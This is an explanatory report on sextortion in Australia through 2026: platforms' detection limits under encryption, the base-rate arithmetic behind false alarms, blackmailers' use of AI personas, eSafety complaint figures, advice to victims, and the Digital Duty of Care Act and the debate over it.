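eSafety says it does not expect companies to build systemic weaknesses into encrypted services. It asks them to scan the parts that are not encrypted, use account signals, make reporting easier and keep researching. Meta said it already used behavioural and account signals where it could not read messages. Apple said its systems against fraud and spam also caught sextortion, because both involve mass messaging and suspicious payment patterns. Neither gave figures that would show how many blackmailers these methods stopped.

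Software on the user's own phone could in principle get around the problem, and Inman Grant has pointed out that such tools are on sale. Apple's nudity detector already works this way alongside encryption, but it doesn't detect threats, and Apple receives no information from it unless the user makes a report. A tool that automatically sent suspicious conversations to the company would give it access to messages that encryption is supposed to keep from it. A private warning on the user's screen would avoid that, but Snap's figures suggest that not many teenagers would act on one.

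Discord objected that the tool it had tried did not produce sufficiently accurate signals. It had checked a sample of the flagged messages, but its published answers to eSafety do not include the results, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the tool was poor or Discord gave up too soon.

Even a good detection tool can produce mostly false alarms when the crime is rare. Suppose a hypothetical service has 10 million conversations, 100 of which involve sextortion, and its software catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would find 90 real cases but also flag about 10,000 innocent conversations, so about 1 flag in 112 would be right. If the company closed flagged accounts automatically, it would ban more than a hundred innocent users for every blackmailer. If moderators spent two minutes on each flag instead, they would need about 336 hours to find the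 90 cases.

Adding account signals can change that result. Suppose 90% of the blackmailers the software flagged were also contacting large numbers of strangers, but only 1% of the innocent users it flagged were. If moderators looked only at accounts with both warning signs, they would have 81 real cases and about 100 false alarms, so nearly half of the flags would be right. The company would miss nine more blackmailers, and the gain would be smaller if innocent users flagged for their language also tended to message many strangers. But language analysis that is too inaccurate to use alone can still be useful alongside other signals, so Discord's finding does not settle whether the company should have kept it.

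No company in the series published an error rate for sextortion. In Meta's figures, about 1% of automated reports on each of its services led a human reviewer to confirm sextortion. That percentage does not measure how often Meta's sextortion tools were right, because the reports covered every kind of rule-breaking and moderators saw only a small share of them.

Language analysis also has to keep up with blackmailers, who Inman Grant said in June 2026 were using generative AI to refine their scripts. This would help them avoid fixed lists of phrases. In July she said investigators still saw the same scripts repeatedly, which suggests that many blackmailers had not yet changed theirs. Models that analyse the meaning of a whole conversation, like the ones Meta was introducing, should be harder to evade than keyword lists, though Meta has not published results for sextortion.

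### What the industry standards require

eSafety explains that the industry standards, which carry civil penalties, require a company to have systems and processes that effectively disrupt and deter attempts to solicit, generate, distribute or store child exploitation material. The company must also add detection technology where appropriate. A blackmailer solicits such material by pressuring a 15-year-old for a nude, or generates it by making a fake nude of the child.

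The standards let companies such as Apple and WhatsApp keep their encryption. A company does not have to detect known abuse material if doing so would create a systemic weakness or make its encryption less effective, but it must then take other appropriate action.

These duties do not cover sextortion of adults. If a blackmailer sends the same threats to two friends aged 17 and 18, the standards require the platform to act only against the exploitation of the 17-year-old. Age limits in the tools can also exclude adults. Discord's abandoned trial covered only teenagers, and its alerts about unfamiliar senders still went only to users up to age 17.

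## AI-made personas, new complaint figures and new law, June to December 2026

In June 2026 eSafety launched "If sextortionists were honest", a campaign that used generative AI to show young men what blackmailers would tell them if they were honest from the start. In eSafety's announcement, Inman Grant said criminals were now using AI too, to create attractive online characters and to fix the typing and grammar mistakes in their scripts that had once given them away.

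She now described blackmailers as "already adept" with face-swapping and voice-cloning tools, whereas in 2024 she had written only of what criminals "could be" doing.

Offenders use the invented character and the polished script to persuade the victim to send a real nude of himself, not to make a fake one, so the usual caution about strangers still works.

A suspicious target can search the web for a stolen profile photo and find its real owner, but this check doesn't work on a newly generated face, which has no earlier copies online. Platforms that look for known bait pictures would miss a new one for the same reason.

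eSafety did not say how many of its cases involved an AI-made character. Such a count would be hard to make, because a victim who was fooled may never learn that the face was artificial. Murray, in *How sextortion scammers get nude images of victims*, reported for the news agency AAP that AI was making it "far easier" for overseas scammers to fool people, but gave no figures either.

The threats that eSafety published with the campaign, taken from victims' screenshots, are full of mistakes, such as "SHARE OR DELTE?" These mistakes don't contradict Inman Grant, since a blackmailer who already has the image no longer needs to sound like an attractive stranger. The opening messages would be better evidence, but eSafety did not publish any.

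Some of the other tricks in the announcement don't need AI. Blackmailers disguise overseas calls and messages with an Australian number, and pass off nudes of earlier victims as their own. They also receive and move money through earlier victims' bank accounts, so an Australian account number does not show that the person asking for money is in Australia. This use of victims' accounts also complicates the account closures that police credited for the fall in reports in 2024, because some of the closed accounts may belong to victims.

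### Advice to victims

Inman Grant still advised victims to keep evidence, report and block the account, get support and not pay, because paying rarely ends the threats. She added that blackmailers use countdowns to force a quick decision and rely on shame to keep victims from asking for help.

eSafety puts collecting evidence first, before the victim blocks anyone. It suggests noting usernames, times, payment requests and any reports already made, and taking screenshots, screen recordings or photos of the messages. Inman Grant said blackmailers favour encrypted apps and apps with disappearing messages because of a "common but incorrect belief" that nobody can capture evidence there.

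Where to report depends on the victim's age, not on whether the image is real or the stranger exists. According to Murray, victims under 18 can go to the ACCCE, while adults should report to the platform where the blackmailer contacted them, and also to eSafety if someone shares the image. In July 2026 Inman Grant said her office succeeded in getting such content taken down 98% of the time, though this figure covers only images already online.

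She also repeated her plea to tell someone. In *Big tech failing to detect sextortion with Australian cases continuing to rise*, Rintoul attributed to her a figure of 17 suicides linked to sextortion "in Victoria alone". The subheading leaves out Victoria, so the number looks like a national total. The article does not give the period, the victims' ages or the evidence for the link, and it does not connect any of the deaths with AI.

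### Are reports still rising?

eSafety received more than 3,300 sextortion reports in 2025. Males made 86% of them, and males aged 18 to 24 made 42%. For July to December alone, eSafety counted 2,206 "individual complaints", including 803 from men aged 18 to 24 and 79 from women of the same age.

According to the headline on Rintoul's article, cases were "continuing to rise". Whether that is right depends on the starting point. The table's figure for the first half of 2025 is the year's total minus the July to December complaints.

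| Period | Sextortion reports to eSafety | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| 2022/23 | 6,187 | 516 |
| 2023/24 | 4,142 | 345 |
| January to June 2025 (inferred) | about 1,100 | about 180 |
| July to December 2025 | 2,206 | 368 |

On these numbers, complaints doubled from the first half of 2025 to the second, but the year's total was still about 47% below that of 2022/23. Even the second-half rate was less than three-quarters of the 2022/23 rate. "Rising again after a long fall" would be more accurate than "continuing to rise".

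The doubling is uncertain because eSafety may have counted "reports" and "individual complaints" differently. Men aged 18 to 24 made 36% of the complaints in the second half, so for their share of the whole year to reach 42%, they must have made about 53% in the first half. A drop that large in six months would be surprising. Missing data could explain the apparent drop, since eSafety's age figures leave out people who did not give their age. If about 300 of the 2,206 complainants gave no age, the young men's share of the rest would be 42% in the second half too.

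eSafety does not appear to have explained the increase. Alongside its figures it cited INHOPE, an international network of reporting hotlines, which described a "sustained increase" in reports of grooming, sexual coercion and sextortion in 2025. That makes a real rise in Australia more plausible, but INHOPE's description covers several offences in many countries. Publicity may also have brought more victims forward, since Inman Grant's Press Club speech and the advisory on nudify apps came out in the last week of June 2025. AI-made characters could have contributed as well, but nothing in the complaint figures separates the cases that involved them.

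Surveys can include victims who never complained. Australian researcher Nicola Henry and her team surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries and found that 14.5% of adults had experienced sextortion. That is somewhat higher than the 11.3% in the Australian survey of adolescents, though the samples are too different to compare closely. The 14.5% figure does not separate cases involving AI from other cases.

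### The Digital Duty of Care Act

On 25 November 2026 Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires online services to prevent foreseeable harm instead of only responding to it. The vote was 36 to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The day before, the Labor government had made a deal with the Greens to get the bill through the Senate.

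In September, the government released an exposure draft of the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* for comment (Parliament of Australia, 2026). Its central duty requires whoever is responsible for an online service to ensure a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under the draft, a company must write a risk assessment at least once a year and before any change to the service that could add new risks. It must identify the foreseeable harms and the features that lead to them, record what it is doing about each, and then take effective measures. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) confirmed that the law as passed includes the annual assessments.

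A company would find it hard to leave sextortion out of such an assessment. The draft's test of what is practicable includes what the company knows, or ought to know, about a harm and how to reduce it. eSafety has published three reports on sextortion and given several companies the scripts that blackmailers use.

It is less clear how much a company must then do. Under the draft, cost and the effect on privacy also count, including whether either is "grossly disproportionate" to the risk. Both stayed in the bill that went to Parliament, and the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) discusses them separately. Apple or WhatsApp could therefore still argue that scanning encrypted messages would reduce users' privacy too much. They would find it harder to defend a missing report button that way.

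The maximum fine is 5% of global turnover or A$109 million, whichever is greater, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026). The 5% is the higher limit for companies with turnover above about A$2.2 billion, which include the largest platforms. The government originally proposed only the A$109 million, and the Greens negotiated the percentage. In July, the communications minister, Anika Wells, said the maximum under the law then in force was A$54.6 million.

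The Greens deal also gave individuals a way to claim damages from a platform that breaches its duty (Taylor, 2026, *Digital duty of care laws*, Lawyers Weekly). This could matter to sextortion victims, who have little chance of suing an anonymous blackmailer overseas. They would probably still have to show that the platform's failure, and not just the blackmailer, caused the harm.

The main duty takes effect in about a year, when it will replace the existing industry codes and standards. The draft also repeals the part of the Online Safety Act that contains the Basic Online Safety Expectations, the basis for eSafety's transparency notices. The bill had its own transparency measures.

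### The power over nudify services

Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reported in early December that the new power over nudify services was already in force, without a year's wait. The Commissioner can now issue removal and blocking notices for apps and websites used or designed mainly to make fake nudes.

In the September draft, such a notice goes to an app store or search engine, not to the nudify service. The company has 24 hours to remove the app, or the links, advertising and access to it. Earlier enforcement depended on the operators' cooperation. The notice avoids this problem because even an operator who ignores eSafety needs customers to find the service. The draft does not limit the power to tools that make images of children, so it would also close the gap over fake nudes of adults that eSafety's staff described in January.

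Because of the word "predominantly", the power would probably not cover a general-purpose chatbot or image editor that can also make fake nudes, however many people misused it, although the duty of care could still apply. Like the earlier blocks on Australian visitors, the power also does little about blackmailers overseas.

### Does the Act cover sextortion of adults?

Unlike the existing standards, the new duty very probably covers sextortion of adults. The draft protects "persons in Australia", not only children, from seriously harmful material and conduct. Its list of such conduct includes conduct "intended to cause serious harm by menacing or harassing an individual", though it does not name sextortion. The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026) adds that the bill's lists of serious harms included deepfake nudes and revenge porn.

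A company could still contest this wording by arguing that a blackmailer intends to make money rather than cause serious harm, or that an image nobody has posted is not yet revenge porn. The first argument is weak, because the blackmailer deliberately frightens the victim to get the money. Courts have not yet had to decide either point.

The draft exempts lawful private communications "solely between consenting adults" from the duty, which may matter more in practice. Blackmail is a crime, so the exception would not cover the threat. But when a stranger asks a 19-year-old for a nude, the conversation may look lawful and consensual to the platform. A company could most easily claim the exception at that point, which is also the best time to intervene. It could not claim the exception if the target were 17.

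### The censorship objection

The conservative opposition's main complaint was about free speech. In September, it said in the Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* that the draft would give politicians sweeping powers over lawful speech and leave too much power with the communications minister. On the day the law passed, opposition leader Angus Taylor called it "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election, ABC News reported. The US ambassador, David Brat, argued that vaguely defined harms and such large penalties would "push platforms to censor lawful speech", and said the law would burden American companies disproportionately.

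Prime Minister Anthony Albanese responded in October that the law would let Australians choose what they see online, instead of "someone in the United States deciding". Stan (2026) reported in *Australia’s online safety chief rejects censorship fears over new bill* that Inman Grant also rejected censorship warnings from Google, Meta, TikTok and Snap.

Albanese's answer about the choice of feeds doesn't address Brat's point that a company facing a huge fine will remove too much. The government's changes to the bill did more to meet that objection. According to The Point, they removed the minister's power to add new harms by regulation and exempted material such as journalism, academic research and entertainment. DIGI, an industry group for internet companies, still called the law too vague.

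Critics worried mostly about categories such as material that promotes "hostile attitudes towards women or gender equality", rather than about blackmail, which is not lawful speech. But Brat's point about incentives also applies to sextortion. A company that fears a fine of 5% of its revenue may close every account its software flags, including those of many innocent users.

### Inspecting the systems, and a new Commissioner

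In a November 2026 statement marking ten years in the role, Inman Grant called for regulators to have the legal powers and technical skills to examine platforms and AI systems themselves, Telecompaper reported.

The new law gives eSafety part of what Inman Grant asked for. Investigators can use fake accounts, known as sock puppets, to test a platform. An investigator could pose as a 16-year-old boy, for example, and see whether the app warns him about a stranger with no mutual friends, and what happens after he reports a threat. DIGI said that this power, together with access to information about how people use online services, raised serious privacy issues. Fake accounts would reveal only what a user can see, so eSafety would need the company's own data to learn how often a detection tool is wrong.

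Someone else will probably lead that work. In October, McConvey (2026) described Inman Grant as the "outgoing" Commissioner in *Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement*. The article also reported that a body with several members might replace the single office she has held since January 2017.
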